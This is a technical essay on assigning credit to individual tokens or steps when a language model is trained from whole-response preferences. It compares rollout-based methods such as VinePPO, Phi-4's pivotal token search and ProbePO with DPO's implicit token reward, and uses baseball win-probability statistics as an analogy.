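Suppose a response starts level with its opponent and then gains two merits worth +1 each, say a clear example and a reliable source. Its chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and then to 0.88. The first merit gets 0.23 of credit and the second gets 0.15, so whichever one the model writes first gets more credit on the probability scale, although both add the same amount to the score. A third would get only 0.07. The credit shrinks because the logistic curve flattens as the lead grows, much as one more run adds little to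 the chances of a baseball team that is already well ahead.

A step can help on one scale and hurt on the other. In an example from Yu, one option always scores 0, while the other scores +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The risky option has an average score of −1.1 but wins nine comparisons out of ten. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and sometimes votes for the lower score, the risky option still wins about 66% of the time. A joke in a formal letter might charm most readers and appall a few. Its credit would then be positive in wins and negative in points, the same kind of conflict as with the deliberate walk in baseball.

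The probability scale seems right for working out what decided one comparison. The score scale suits a developer who cares how bad the worst answers are, but it depends more on the reward model, because the spacing of the scores comes from the Bradley-Terry assumption. Yu shows that, with an error-free judge, win rates against other attempts depend only on the order of the outcomes, so any rescaling that preserves that order leaves them unchanged.

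*PAMT* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic scale for machine translation. A fixed model is given the first few steps of another model's reasoning and computes the log-probability of a reference translation. A step's credit is the change in that number when the step is added. Raising the probability from 1% to 2% therefore gets as much credit as raising it from 40% to 80%. The method needs no rollouts, but it measures how predictable the reference translation has become, not whether anyone would prefer the result.

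### Methods that compute these credits with rollouts

Several training methods already estimate the value of a prefix by completing it many times. The best-developed ones use checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, instead of preferences. In these methods, a prefix's value is the chance that the final answer will be correct. A program checks the answer, and there is no comparison response.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) divides a solution into steps. At each boundary, it gives the model the solution so far, samples nine continuations and calculates the fraction that reach the correct answer. If four of the nine are correct before a step and seven after it, every token in the step receives a credit of 7/9 − 4/9 = +0.33. The model doesn't train on these continuations. On competition problems, most steps barely changed the chance of success. In one solution, a single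 step supplied the key insight, and the model always finished correctly from there.

Microsoft's method for its Phi-4 model measures how single tokens change the chance of success. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with a solution by OpenAI's GPT-4o to a problem that the model had a 31% chance of solving. They estimated the chance of success after each token from 529 continuations, and marked the tokens that changed it by at least 0.2. One of these was the word "negative", which made success likely, though the model had only a 0.31 probability of writing it. A later token, with a probability of 0.12, lowered the chance of success again. DPO on the whole solution would have encouraged both tokens.

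Doing this after every token is expensive, so the Phi-4 team used a shortcut called pivotal token search:

1. Estimate the chance of success at the start and the end of a response.
2. If the two differ by at least a set threshold, split the response and repeat the test on each part.
3. Stop when the change across a part is below the threshold or only one token is left, and keep the single tokens with large changes.
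4. Turn each into a DPO pair that has the preceding text as its prompt, a token that raises the chance of success as the preferred response, and one that lowers it as the rejected response.

The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel. With a threshold of 0.25, it would stop immediately on the four-step answer, whose value rises by only 0.20 from start to finish, and would never find the false claim.

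A token can have negative credit without being a mistake. In one example from Abdin and colleagues, the model has to solve an equation with fractions. It can cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator separately. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies, so the search marks the other method as the one to avoid. That is sensible for training this model, but it would be wrong as a judgment of the mathematics, and a different continuation policy might reverse the preference.

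The Phi-4 team applied the search to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. For more general quality, they ran a second round of DPO on about 850,000 pairs of complete responses, which GPT-4o had scored for accuracy, style and detail. They didn't try to divide those judgments among tokens.

ProbePO, a method from Hu and colleagues, saves rollouts by valuing only a few prefixes. For each mathematics problem, the model writes eight solutions. The method picks up to five boundaries between reasoning steps, where the model is most uncertain about its next tokens, and samples eight continuations from each. It then pulls each estimated success rate towards the average result of the eight solutions, as if it had seen four more continuations with that average. If six of the eight continuations succeed and the group's average is 0.5, the estimate becomes (6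 + 2) / 12 = 0.67 instead of 0.75. Finally, it uses the changes in value to redistribute GRPO's uniform credit within each solution, without changing the average credit per token.

One of their examples follows much the same course as the four-step answer. The problem is to count the three-step paths along the edges of a cube from one corner to the opposite corner. The first part of the model's response correctly establishes that a path needs one move in each of three directions. The second part turns to a less promising search through the cube's corners. The third returns to the moves and counts their possible orders, which gives six. The three parts receive credits of +0.34, −0.41 and +0.72, whereas GRPO would have given them all the same credit. When the researchers used 32 continuations instead of eight, the middle credit shrank to −0.10, so its size depended a good deal on which rollouts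 they happened to draw.

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, choose a different continuation policy. At each boundary they make the model answer almost at once, with a limit of, for example, 16 tokens, and use the share of correct answers as the value. Each segment of a solution then receives

credit = R + 0.3 × (γ × value after − value before),

where R is 1 if the whole solution is correct and 0 if it isn't. The factor γ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. If a long segment raises the value from 0.6 to 0.7, the bracket comes to 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.03 instead of +0.10. This charge is meant to discourage padding, but because of it the brackets no longer add up to the total change in value.

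A sound but half-finished derivation can have a high value under VinePPO's policy and a low one under SHAPE's, because 16 tokens aren't enough to complete it. The zero-average property also fails for SHAPE, since the model that writes the solution doesn't stop and answer at every boundary. If ordinary reasoning gradually prepares the model to answer, the reasoning steps will raise the value on average.

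Even a small change to the continuations has some effect of this kind. One of the models that Hu and colleagues trained sometimes reached the length limit before giving an answer, so they cut those continuations short and prompted it to answer. Only 2% of continuations needed this, but they point out that the average then measures the value under the modified policy.

Ai and colleagues leave tasks with subjective judgments, such as creative writing, to future work. Yu comes closer to preferences, with a method that learns from comparisons alone. At chosen moments, it takes every pair of attempts still under way and compares what happened from then on. An action's credit is its average result in these comparisons, minus the result a trained model predicts from the two situations. Most of the experiments involve simulated control tasks, not text. For prose, a judge would have to compare the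 second halves of two answers whose first halves differ, and it's hard to see how the first halves could be kept from influencing the judgment.

The measure defined above avoids this difficulty because the judge always sees complete responses. But with 100 continuations from each of the first four prefixes in the example, and 100 votes on the finished answer, a developer would need 500 verdicts where ordinary preference training needs one. An AI judge could supply that many, but paid contractors could do so for only a handful of answers.

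### What a text allows that a game does not

In some ways a text is easier to value than a game. One policy writes all of it, so credit for a sentence doesn't have to be split among several players, as credit for a baseball play does among the batter, pitcher and fielder. The comparison response also can't interfere with the text the way an opposing team can interfere with a play.

The effect of each action is also known in advance. A sampled token is added to the end of the prefix, whereas what follows a hit in baseball depends partly on the wind, the bounce and the fielders. In Pan and Schölkopf's terms, there is no luck between one token and the next, so all the luck is in the verdict on the response.

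A developer's biggest advantage over a baseball analyst is being able to replay a text from any point. Analysts have to pool games between different teams to value one situation. A developer can restart a language model from exactly the same prefix as often as compute allows, without summarising the situation in a few numbers. Most simulated environments in reinforcement learning can restart only from the beginning, as Kazemnejad and colleagues note. Replay also removes some of the guesswork about what would have happened otherwise. Tango had to imagine the Cubs' shortstop making the play, whereas a developer can delete the false claim and see what the model writes in its place.

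Zhang adds that feeding the text back doesn't restore the model's exact internal state, since stored intermediate results and the random number generator may differ. The survey recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to measure how much they vary. The problem is more serious for agents that use tools, because feeding back the record of a session doesn't undo a purchase or restore a deleted file, and a website may respond differently the second time. If something outside the text affected the result, the record alone may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or did harm.

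## Does the judgment fix the credits, or only their sum?

To calculate the credits for the four-step answer, a developer would need verdicts on many different continuations (rollouts) of its unfinished parts. Ordinary preference data contain only verdicts on complete responses. More of these verdicts can't replace the rollouts, because each depends only on the sum of a response's credits. Even an unlimited number wouldn't determine how that sum is divided among the tokens.

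### Many splits fit the same preferences

Suppose a response of two tokens has a score of 1 under the Bradley-Terry model. The tokens could have credits of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4. Each split adds up to 1, and the chance that a judge prefers this response to another depends only on the two responses' totals. So we can't determine which split is right by comparing the complete response with others.

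Other responses that begin with the same token might seem to narrow the choice, since the token should get the same credit in all of them. They don't, because later tokens can absorb any change. Take any function Φ that gives each prefix a number, and add its change to each token's credit:

new credit = old credit + Φ(prefix with the token) − Φ(prefix before it)

The intermediate values cancel, as they do for win probabilities, so a response's total changes by Φ at its end minus Φ at its start. If Φ is zero at every end and has the same value at every start, all totals change by the same amount and no preference changes. If the responses being compared always share a prompt, they also share a start, so Φ's starting value can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, setting Φ to 4 after the first token and 0 at the start and the end turns the split (1, 0) into (5, −4).

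Φ doesn't have to be related to quality. For example, it could be the number of commas the model has written so far, reset to zero when the response ends. Each comma then gains one point of credit, the last token loses all those points, and no judge's preferences change.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of change potential-based shaping. Rafailov and colleagues treat two token rewards as equivalent if they differ only in this way, and show that equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories can determine. A trajectory is any sequence of states and actions, such as a response. Even if judges err exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the comparisons determine the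 step rewards only up to potential-based shaping, and don't constrain the rewards for steps that can never occur. Exact scores for every trajectory would still leave Φ free everywhere except at the start and the end.

For text, this means that the judgment doesn't rule out any split of the total. Suppose two rules credit each token based on the text so far and agree on the total for every response. Let Φ be the amount by which the first rule's running total exceeds the second's at each prefix. Only one sequence of tokens leads to a given prefix, so Φ is well defined. It is zero at the start, where neither rule has given any credit, and zero at the end, where the totals agree. The credits that the two rules give a token therefore differ only by the change in Φ, and no set of whole-response preferences can distinguish the rules.

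Skalse and colleagues also show that comparing fragments of trajectories would remove the ambiguity if the comparisons included extreme cases, such as a single step against no steps. Their proof assumes that the judge values a fragment by the rewards inside it. It's doubtful that people would judge text this way. A rater choosing between two half-written letters will probably imagine how each would end, and so will be judging each prefix's value under an unstated continuation policy.

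The ambiguity is often harmless in training, because all the equivalent rewards have the same best policy. It matters more when someone reads the credits as a description of a response. *Se-DPO* (2026) weights tokens unequally in DPO, based partly on the implicit token reward, DPO's log-ratio score for a single token. The paper acknowledges that this reward is not unique and defends it as a convention that improves results.

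### Three conditions that leave one split

To single out one split, we have to ask for more than the right total. Three conditions are enough:

1. The credits of a response add up to its outcome minus the starting value, which is the value of the prompt before the model has written anything.
2. Each credit depends only on the text up to and including its token.
3. From any prefix, the credit of the next token averages zero when the continuation policy chooses that token.

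These are the sum condition, the no-hindsight condition and the zero-average condition.

The outcome is the finished response's score or its chance of winning, so no token or step gets credit for randomness in the judge's vote. The proof applies to both checked mathematics answers and preferences.

Win probability added is the only rule that meets all three conditions. Let c₁, c₂, … be the credits, s₀ the prompt, sₜ the prefix after t tokens, and V the prefix value. To see why the rule is unique, we fix any prefix sₜ and average both sides of the sum condition over all the ways the continuation policy could finish the response.

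The outcome averages V(sₜ), because that is how we defined the value of a prefix. The credits up to cₜ stay the same, because they depend only on text that is already there. Every later credit averages zero. This leaves

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ = V(sₜ) − V(s₀).

The same argument one token earlier gives

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ₋₁ = V(sₜ₋₁) − V(s₀).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives cₜ = V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁), which is the change in value.

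Mathematicians call these credits martingale differences, meaning that each one averages zero given everything before it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this split standard. The split depends on a continuation policy as well as the judgment, and different policies can produce any of the three splits of the two-token response. Suppose the first token can lead to three endings, which score 1, 9 and −1, and that this response has the ending that scores 1. Suppose also that the average response to the prompt scores 0 under each policy.

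| What the continuation policy writes after the first token | Value after the first token | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Always the ending that scores 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| The endings that score 1 and −1, equally often | 0 | 0, 1 |
| The endings that score 1 and 9, equally often | 5 | 5, −4 |

The judge gives each ending the same score in all three rows. The last token gets −4 in the bottom row because the model had an even chance of producing a much better ending instead.

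### What the sum and zero-average conditions rule out

Without the sum condition, a rule could give every token zero credit and still meet the other two conditions. Uniform credit also breaks the sum condition, because its total grows with the length of the response. A developer who only wants the model to improve may not mind this.

The starting value in the sum condition is also fixed. If credits average zero at every step, their total averages zero too, so the starting value, which we subtract from the outcome, must be the average outcome. Skoog's adjusted baseball credits add up to the runs actually scored, with no average subtracted, so they no longer average zero.

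*S2T-RLHF* (2026) keeps the sum but not the zero average. It divides a response's reward among its sentences in shares that are never negative and add up to one. If the four-step answer had a positive reward, its false claim would get some of that reward or none, but never a penalty. Shares can therefore add up correctly without accurately showing what helped and what hurt.

The credits also meet the sum condition if the last token gets the whole outcome minus the starting value and every other token gets zero. This split needs no hindsight, and PPO's reward has roughly this form before the value function spreads it backwards. But this split fails the zero-average condition, because the last token of an excellent answer would get a large credit just for ending it.

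In *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021), Pan, Gürtler and colleagues argue that the zero average is part of what it means for an action to have an effect. An effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. "Otherwise" is clear when there are only two possible actions, but a language model has thousands of possible next tokens. The paper compares each action with what would normally have happened, defined as the average under the policy. *RUDDER* (2018) reaches much the same condition for a practical reason. It tries to redistribute a delayed reward so that the expected future reward is always zero and the learner doesn't have to wait for the delayed reward.

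People who want credit to measure quality have reason to object, because what is normal for a model may be bad. Suppose a model invents a quotation 95% of the time at a certain point, and that this lowers its chance of winning by 0.4 compared with leaving the quotation out. Inventing it gets a credit of only −0.05 × 0.4 = −0.02, while leaving it out gets 0.95 × 0.4 = +0.38. These numbers are sensible for training, which should encourage the rare good choice, but −0.02 is far too lenient as a measure of the quotation's quality. Someone who objects to this could use a careful writer as the continuation policy instead, and the credits would then average zero for that writer. The objection is therefore about which policy to use.

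Pan and colleagues hoped that advantages would stay stable as the policy changes. If an action affects only the next moment, later changes in the policy don't alter its advantage, and in one simple video game they found that advantages varied less during training than expected returns. But they warn that this may not hold in tree-like environments, where each action leads to a completely different branch. Text is formally such an environment, since two different prefixes never become the same. The problem may be milder in practice because many differences in wording have no effect on what follows. Still, a token's credit can change when the policy changes how it continues the text.

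### Two choices that have to match

The no-hindsight condition is the hardest of the three to defend for text, because the judge reads the whole response before deciding. For example, a model might write a letter by picking a formal or informal style at random, with equal chances, for the opening and again for the closing. The judge gives the letter 1 if the two styles match and 0 if they don't. In this case, the model picks formal both times.

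The letter's value starts at 0.5 and is still 0.5 after the opening, because the closing will match half the time whichever opening the model has chosen. The closing then raises the value to 1. Sequential credit is the change in value as each part is written, so the opening gets 0 and the closing gets 0.5.

The Shapley value, which some training methods compute for pieces of text, averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. We redraw at random any part that hasn't been added yet. Whichever of the opening and the closing is added first gets 0 and the other gets 0.5, so each gets 0.25 on average.

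Leave-one-out credit measures how much the average outcome falls when we redraw one part and keep the rest of the letter. Redrawing either part would lower the average outcome from 1 to 0.5, so each part gets 0.5.

| Rule | Opening | Closing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential credit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out credit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The outcome minus the starting value is 0.5, so leave-one-out credit breaks the sum condition by counting the match twice. The Shapley value has the right total, and here it also averages zero at each choice, but it can only be computed in hindsight, because the same formal opening gets +0.25 if the closing matches and −0.25 if it doesn't.

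Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The credits must add up to the outcome minus a baseline. If we add two outcomes or rescale them, the credits must add or rescale in the same way. A part that never changes the outcome must get no credit. Two parts must get equal credit if they always make the same difference when added to the same other parts. Sequential credit violates only this last axiom, symmetry, because it gives unequal credit to the opening and the closing, which have interchangeable effects on the match.

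Frye and colleagues argue for dropping symmetry when the parts have a known causal order. The remaining axioms then allow any weighted average over orders, and putting all the weight on the order of writing gives sequential credit. The order can change the credits a lot. In one experiment, they used Shapley values to explain a neural network's predictions of who earned more than $50,000. Sex had a relatively small value. When they put it, along with age, race and native country, ahead of facts such as marital status and education, sex had the largest value, even though the network and its predictions were the same.

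Another difficulty with the symmetric rules is deciding how to redraw earlier text while keeping later text. Suppose the model now matches its closing to its opening 90% of the time. Sequential credit gives the closing 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. For the opening's leave-one-out credit, we could keep the formal closing and toss a coin for the opening, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Or we could draw the opening from letters that end formally, 90% of which also begin formally, which gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The coin toss produces many letters that the model would seldom write. Frye and colleagues describe the same problem in data about people, where redrawing one fact at random can produce a husband who has never married. Sequential credit avoids this problem because it always keeps the beginning and redraws the end, in the order a language model writes.

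### Two home runs in a 10–9 win

Baseball fans have argued over the same question. In FanGraphs' *I Think Win Probability Added Is a Neat Statistic*, Ben Clemens imagines a game in which the San Francisco Giants lead 5–0 in the third inning when Joc Pederson hits a two-run home run. By the start of the ninth, the Giants trail 9–8. Pederson hits another two-run home run, and they win 10–9.

If either home run is taken away, the Giants lose 9–8, so leave-one-out gives each one full credit for the win. Win probability added gives the first home run very little credit, because the Giants were already well ahead, and gives the second a great deal. Critics of the statistic find this difference arbitrary, particularly if different players hit the home runs.

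Clemens replies that the rest of a game depends on what has already happened. Managers choose their pitchers according to the score, so we can't delete a home run from the third inning and assume that the next six innings would have gone the same way. He cites a real game in which the New York Mets were losing 13–3 and let a player who wasn't a pitcher throw the ninth inning. Their opponents scored eight more runs, and Clemens doesn't believe anyone could seriously call those runs as important as the team's first eight.

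He then supposes that the Giants were the visiting team and lost 11–10 by giving up a two-run home run in the last half of the ninth. If later events can change a play's credit, both of Pederson's home runs become worthless, although he did the same thing. Clemens thinks credit should reflect what a player could do at the time, which is to raise the team's chance of winning as much as possible.

Keith Woolner, writing for Baseball Prospectus about the 2001 season, took the opposite view. His measure, Contribution, divides credit only after a team has won. A reader complained that a hit that put a team ahead in the fifth inning would lose its value if the pitcher gave up the lead in the sixth, then regain it if a teammate homered in the eighth. Woolner agreed that it would, but said he was asking how to divide the credit for a win, not how well someone played, and that there was nothing to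 divide until the team won.

Another reader asked how far the hindsight should go. If a team wins 115 games but needed only 95 to reach the playoffs, perhaps every player's credit should be multiplied by 95/115. Woolner agreed that this was the logical conclusion of the idea, and said he didn't expect to use the measure regularly.

For training a language model, Clemens has the better argument. When the model chooses an opening, it hasn't written the closing yet, and neither opening makes a match more likely. Rewarding the formal opening after a match would teach the model nothing useful about openings, though the effect would cancel over many letters. His point about managers also applies, because a model that had written a different opening would often have continued differently.

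Woolner's question makes more sense for a judge who has the finished letter. If someone asks why the letter did well, "because the opening and the closing match" is a better answer than "because of the closing". Leave-one-out credit shows that changing either one would have hurt the letter, but it doesn't divide the result between them. The three conditions give the right split for someone choosing what to write next, but a reader explaining a verdict can reasonably reject the condition about hindsight.

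### Step rewards fitted to totals

A developer could also split the judgment by regression. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020), the learner receives only the sum of the rewards in each trajectory. It estimates the reward for each step by least squares, which finds the step rewards whose sums come closest to the observed totals.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that rewards fitted this way can be good enough to evaluate policies. They assume that the true step rewards are among the candidates, and that total rewards lie between 0 and 1. With high probability, the error in a policy's estimated average total is then at most a constant times

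H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidates / δ) / n).

H is the number of steps, n is the number of labelled trajectories, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage, as the largest factor by which the policy under evaluation takes any action in any state more often than the policy that produced the data. Quadrupling the number of trajectories halves the bound. If trajectories are twice as long and nothing else changes, eight times as many are needed to keep the same bound.

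Surprisingly, coverage of single steps is enough. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with two actions, left and right, and the state records only the step number. The data come from a policy that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, and we want to evaluate a policy that always goes left. The new policy goes left twice as often at each step, so C is 2. But it produces the trajectory with 20 left turns about a million times as often, so a bound based on coverage of whole trajectories would be useless.

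The proof relies on different beginnings leading to the same state. Suppose the fitted rewards are a point too high for one beginning and correct for another. If they are a point too low for the ending, the first beginning's total comes out right, but the same ending also follows the other beginning, whose total is then a point too low. The regression would detect that mismatch, but it can't detect an error that all the beginnings share. If the fitted rewards are a point too high for every route into a state and a point too low for every route out of it, all the totals are still correct.

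This leftover error is the freedom that Φ describes. Jia and colleagues point out that large errors of opposite sign can cancel within a trajectory, and their theorem still holds when this happens because it concerns only average totals. Step rewards of 5 and −4 may therefore evaluate every policy perfectly even if the true rewards are 1 and 0. The theorem supports using the fitted rewards to compare policies, but it gives no reason to trust the reward for a particular step.

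Jia and colleagues extend the result to preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, but with a weaker bound. The bound gains a factor of V × e^(2V), where V is the range of possible scores. For a range of five points, e^(2V) alone is about 22,000. A response that leads by five points wins 99.3% of its comparisons, so the verdicts carry little information about the size of its lead.

The theorem's main benefit also disappears for ordinary text. Jia and colleagues note that when each state contains all the previous tokens, covering single steps amounts to covering whole trajectories. In the 20-step example, the text would record every turn so far, so C would be about a million instead of 2. A reward model may still generalise between similar prefixes, but the theorem's bound doesn't account for this.

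Later work shows how much more data learning can require when each trajectory has only one label. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that learning from existing data then takes more data by a factor of H, the trajectory length, than with a reward at every step, and that no method can avoid this. They find the same dependence on length for preferences. But if the outcome is 1 only when every step succeeds, as in a proof that one wrong line can invalidate, the number of trajectories needed can double with each extra step. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, consider learners that collect their own data. If such a learner fits the rewards first and then decides what to explore, it can get stuck collecting uninformative data, and in the worst case no amount of data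 is enough.

A regression can recover the individual credits if it includes the continuation policy. Pan and colleagues also fit credits to totals, but they allow only credits that average zero under the policy, and they prove that the best fit is then each action's advantage. Pan and Schölkopf extend this to data from a different policy, provided that policy takes every possible action often enough. In *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the credits may depend on the entire history, as they do in text, and the solution is still unique for the histories the data cover. The experiments in these papers use video games and other simulated tasks with numerical rewards, so they don't show how well the method would work on human preferences between long answers.

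## What does the token reward hidden in DPO measure?

DPO seems to offer a split of the judgment at no extra cost. Once training is over, anyone who has both the trained model and the reference policy can compute an implicit token reward for every token of a response:

implicit token reward = β × log( π(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix) )

Here π is the trained model and π_ref is the reference policy. If β is 0.1, a token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a reward of +0.07, and one whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.02 gets −0.23.

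These token rewards add up to the score that DPO gives the whole response only because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The same would be true of any two language models, even if neither had been trained on preferences. To find out what each token's reward means, Rafailov and colleagues worked out what it would equal if training succeeded perfectly.

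### From a token's reward to its log ratio

The derivation starts from the aim of classical preference training, which is to maximize reward without moving too far from the reference policy. Suppose that writing token a after prefix s earns a reward r(s, a), and that each token a policy writes incurs a penalty of β × log(π/π_ref). The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected total reward, minus penalties, that any policy can achieve from s onwards. It is zero once the response has ended.

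1. The best policy, π*, multiplies each token's reference probability by exp( [r(s, a) + V*(s + a)] / β ). It then divides all the results by whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. That number is exp( V*(s) / β ), so π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp( [r(s, a) + V*(s + a) − V*(s)] / β ).
3. Dividing by π_ref, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β × log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s + a) − V*(s).

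The implicit token reward is therefore the token's own reward plus the change in optimal value. When we add these up over a response, the intermediate values cancel and leave the total reward minus V*(prompt). V*(prompt) is the same for two responses to one prompt, so it cancels when we compare them. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives exactly the loss that DPO uses. The derivation gives DPO's implicit token rewards a new interpretation without changing the training.

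### A play value with an optimistic baseline

With whole-response judgments, the only reward is the score R that arrives when the response ends. If we let the value of a finished response be its score, each token's implicit reward is simply the change in V*. Working backwards from the end of the response, we get

V*(s) = β × log( E[ exp(R / β) ] ),

where the expectation averages over all the ways the reference policy could finish the response from s.

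This is a play-value model. It has the same form as the change in expected score discussed earlier, with the reference policy as the continuation policy, but it uses a different average. The exponential gives high scores much more weight than low ones, so V*, the baseline for each token, is never below the ordinary average and is usually above it.

Suppose the reference policy's completions of a prefix score 0 or 2 equally often. At β = 1, the average of exp(0) and exp(2) is 4.19, and its logarithm is 1.43, so the prefix's value is 1.43 instead of the average score of 1. The table also shows the credit for the next token if that token determines the response's score.

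| β | Value before the token | Credit if it leads to 2 | Credit if it leads to 0 | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.05 | +0.95 | −1.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 1.43 | +0.57 | −1.43 | −0.43 |
| 0.1 | 1.93 | +0.07 | −1.93 | −0.93 |

As β falls, the value moves from that of the average continuation towards that of the best one. At β = 0.1, the good token gets almost no credit because the baseline is already close to the value of a good ending. A baseball analyst would get similar credits by assuming that every team will play the rest of the game about as well as possible. Home runs would then get very little credit, and every out would get a large penalty.

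The low settings of β are the realistic ones. *Se-DPO*, the method that weights tokens unequally, uses 0.1 for some models and 0.01 for others. The effect of β depends on its size relative to the spread of the scores, so a β of 0.1 would be less extreme if all the likely continuations scored within a tenth of a point of each other.

V* is an optimistic baseline, so it drops little after a mistake that the model could still correct. In the four-step answer, the response won 55% of the time if the model corrected its false claim and 5% if it didn't. On the Bradley-Terry scale, those are scores of about 0.2 and −2.9 against the comparison response. If the reference policy corrects the claim half the time, the correction raises the ordinary average by 1.57 points but raises V* by only 0.07 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy corrects the claim once in 100 attempts, V* after the claim is still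 only 0.46 points below the score of the corrected answer, while the ordinary average is 3.1 points below it.

The token reward also has an upper limit of β × log(1/π_ref), because no probability can exceed 1. At β = 0.1, the reward for the "not" that the reference model gave a 99% probability is at most 0.001. The reward has no lower limit, because training can push a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

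### A negative number need not mean a bad token

Win probability added averages zero at every prefix when the continuation policy chooses the next token, but the implicit token reward doesn't. Rafailov and colleagues show that when the reference policy chooses the token, the implicit reward averages −β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only if they are identical. When the trained model chooses the token, the average is positive. In the example with β = 1, the best policy picks the good token 88% of the time, and the average credit under that policy is +0.33.

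This explains why DPO often makes the preferred responses less likely rather than more likely, which had puzzled people who use it. Engineers commonly train the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO. Those responses then resemble the reference policy's own writing, which must get a negative reward on average. When Rafailov and colleagues used supervised training before DPO, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell during DPO, although the gap between them grew. Without the supervised training, the rewards showed little trend, and those of the preferred responses stayed above zero. A preferred response can therefore have a negative total reward, and many of its good tokens can have negative rewards.

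Researchers also disagree about how to read a positive number. By the derivation, a high reward for a token in a rejected response means that the token improved the response's prospects. *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) treats the same number as a risk score. It penalises tokens in rejected responses that have unusually high log ratios, as places where the model has become too confident in poor text. A high number could reflect either a good token or a mistake in training, so we can't tell which reading is right from the number alone.

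### Why an exact fit leaves only one split

Token credits can change by any function Φ of the prefix and still fit the same whole-response preferences, as long as the totals stay the same. DPO nevertheless gives each token one definite number, because a language model's probabilities must add up to 1 after every prefix.

This removes the freedom one token at a time, working back from the end of the response. At a prefix s of the maximum length, the next token must end the response, so Φ is zero after every possible token. A shift by Φ therefore subtracts Φ(s) from every credit at s. That multiplies all the next-token probabilities by the same factor, and they still add up to 1 only if Φ(s) is zero. The same argument then applies one token earlier, and so on back to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues locate the same freedom in the model's logits, the raw numbers that it turns into probabilities.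 Adding a constant to every logit at a prefix changes Φ there but leaves the probabilities the same.

DPO thus keeps the sum and no-hindsight conditions, with V*(prompt) as the starting value, but replaces the zero-average condition with the requirement that exp(credit/β) average 1 under the reference policy. This requirement is just as definite, but harder to justify to someone who only wants to know what a sentence contributed.

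The argument needs the right total for every possible response, including those that nobody has judged. Without these totals, the probabilities can add up to 1 in many ways. Suppose that the reference policy is equally likely to choose a formal or informal opening for a letter, and does the same for the closing. The data contain one comparison, in which the judge prefers the all-formal letter to the all-informal one. Here are two models that DPO could produce.

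| Letter | In the data | Reference policy | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal opening, formal closing | Preferred | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Informal opening, informal closing | Rejected | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Formal opening, informal closing | No | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Informal opening, formal closing | No | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Model 1 opens formally 80% of the time, but its closings are still random. Model 2 closes formally 80% of the time, but its openings are still random. DPO's loss is the same for both because they assign the same probabilities to the two letters in the data. At β = 1, the token rewards for the preferred letter add up to log(0.40/0.25) = +0.47 in each model, but the whole amount falls on the opening in Model 1 and on the closing in Model 2.

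A judge could tell the two models apart by comparing the mixed letters, but real responses have far too many combinations to compare. *Se-DPO*'s main experiments use about 60,000 pairs per model, each with a different prompt or a different pair of answers, and even one prompt has vastly more possible answers than that. How the trained model treats the unjudged answers depends on how the neural network generalises.

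The judged pairs don't determine the size of the token rewards either. If each pair has only one verdict, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' total rewards grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The size of the token rewards then depends partly on when the engineer stops training.

We can therefore read the numbers as credit only if we accept the optimistic baseline and assume that the model has generalised correctly to responses outside its data. The baseline is a choice, but researchers can test the assumption about generalisation.

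### The edited Reddit summaries

The earliest evidence was encouraging. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone had told an interviewer they would ask for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000, and was then offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed the offer in a correct summary to "250k" and the job to a "management position", then colored each token by its implicit reward.

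The colors highlighted both false phrases and changed little elsewhere, even between the two errors. In two other examples, they highlighted "busted knee" in the summary of a post about shin splints and "iPhone" in the summary of a post about choosing a video camera. The model had learned from judgments of whole summaries, without labels showing which words were wrong.

Rafailov and colleagues call this a qualitative result and ask for larger studies. We also can't tell whether the colors reflect falsehood or unexpectedness, because all three edits insert something that is both. An edit that inserted an unusual but accurate phrase would help to separate them.

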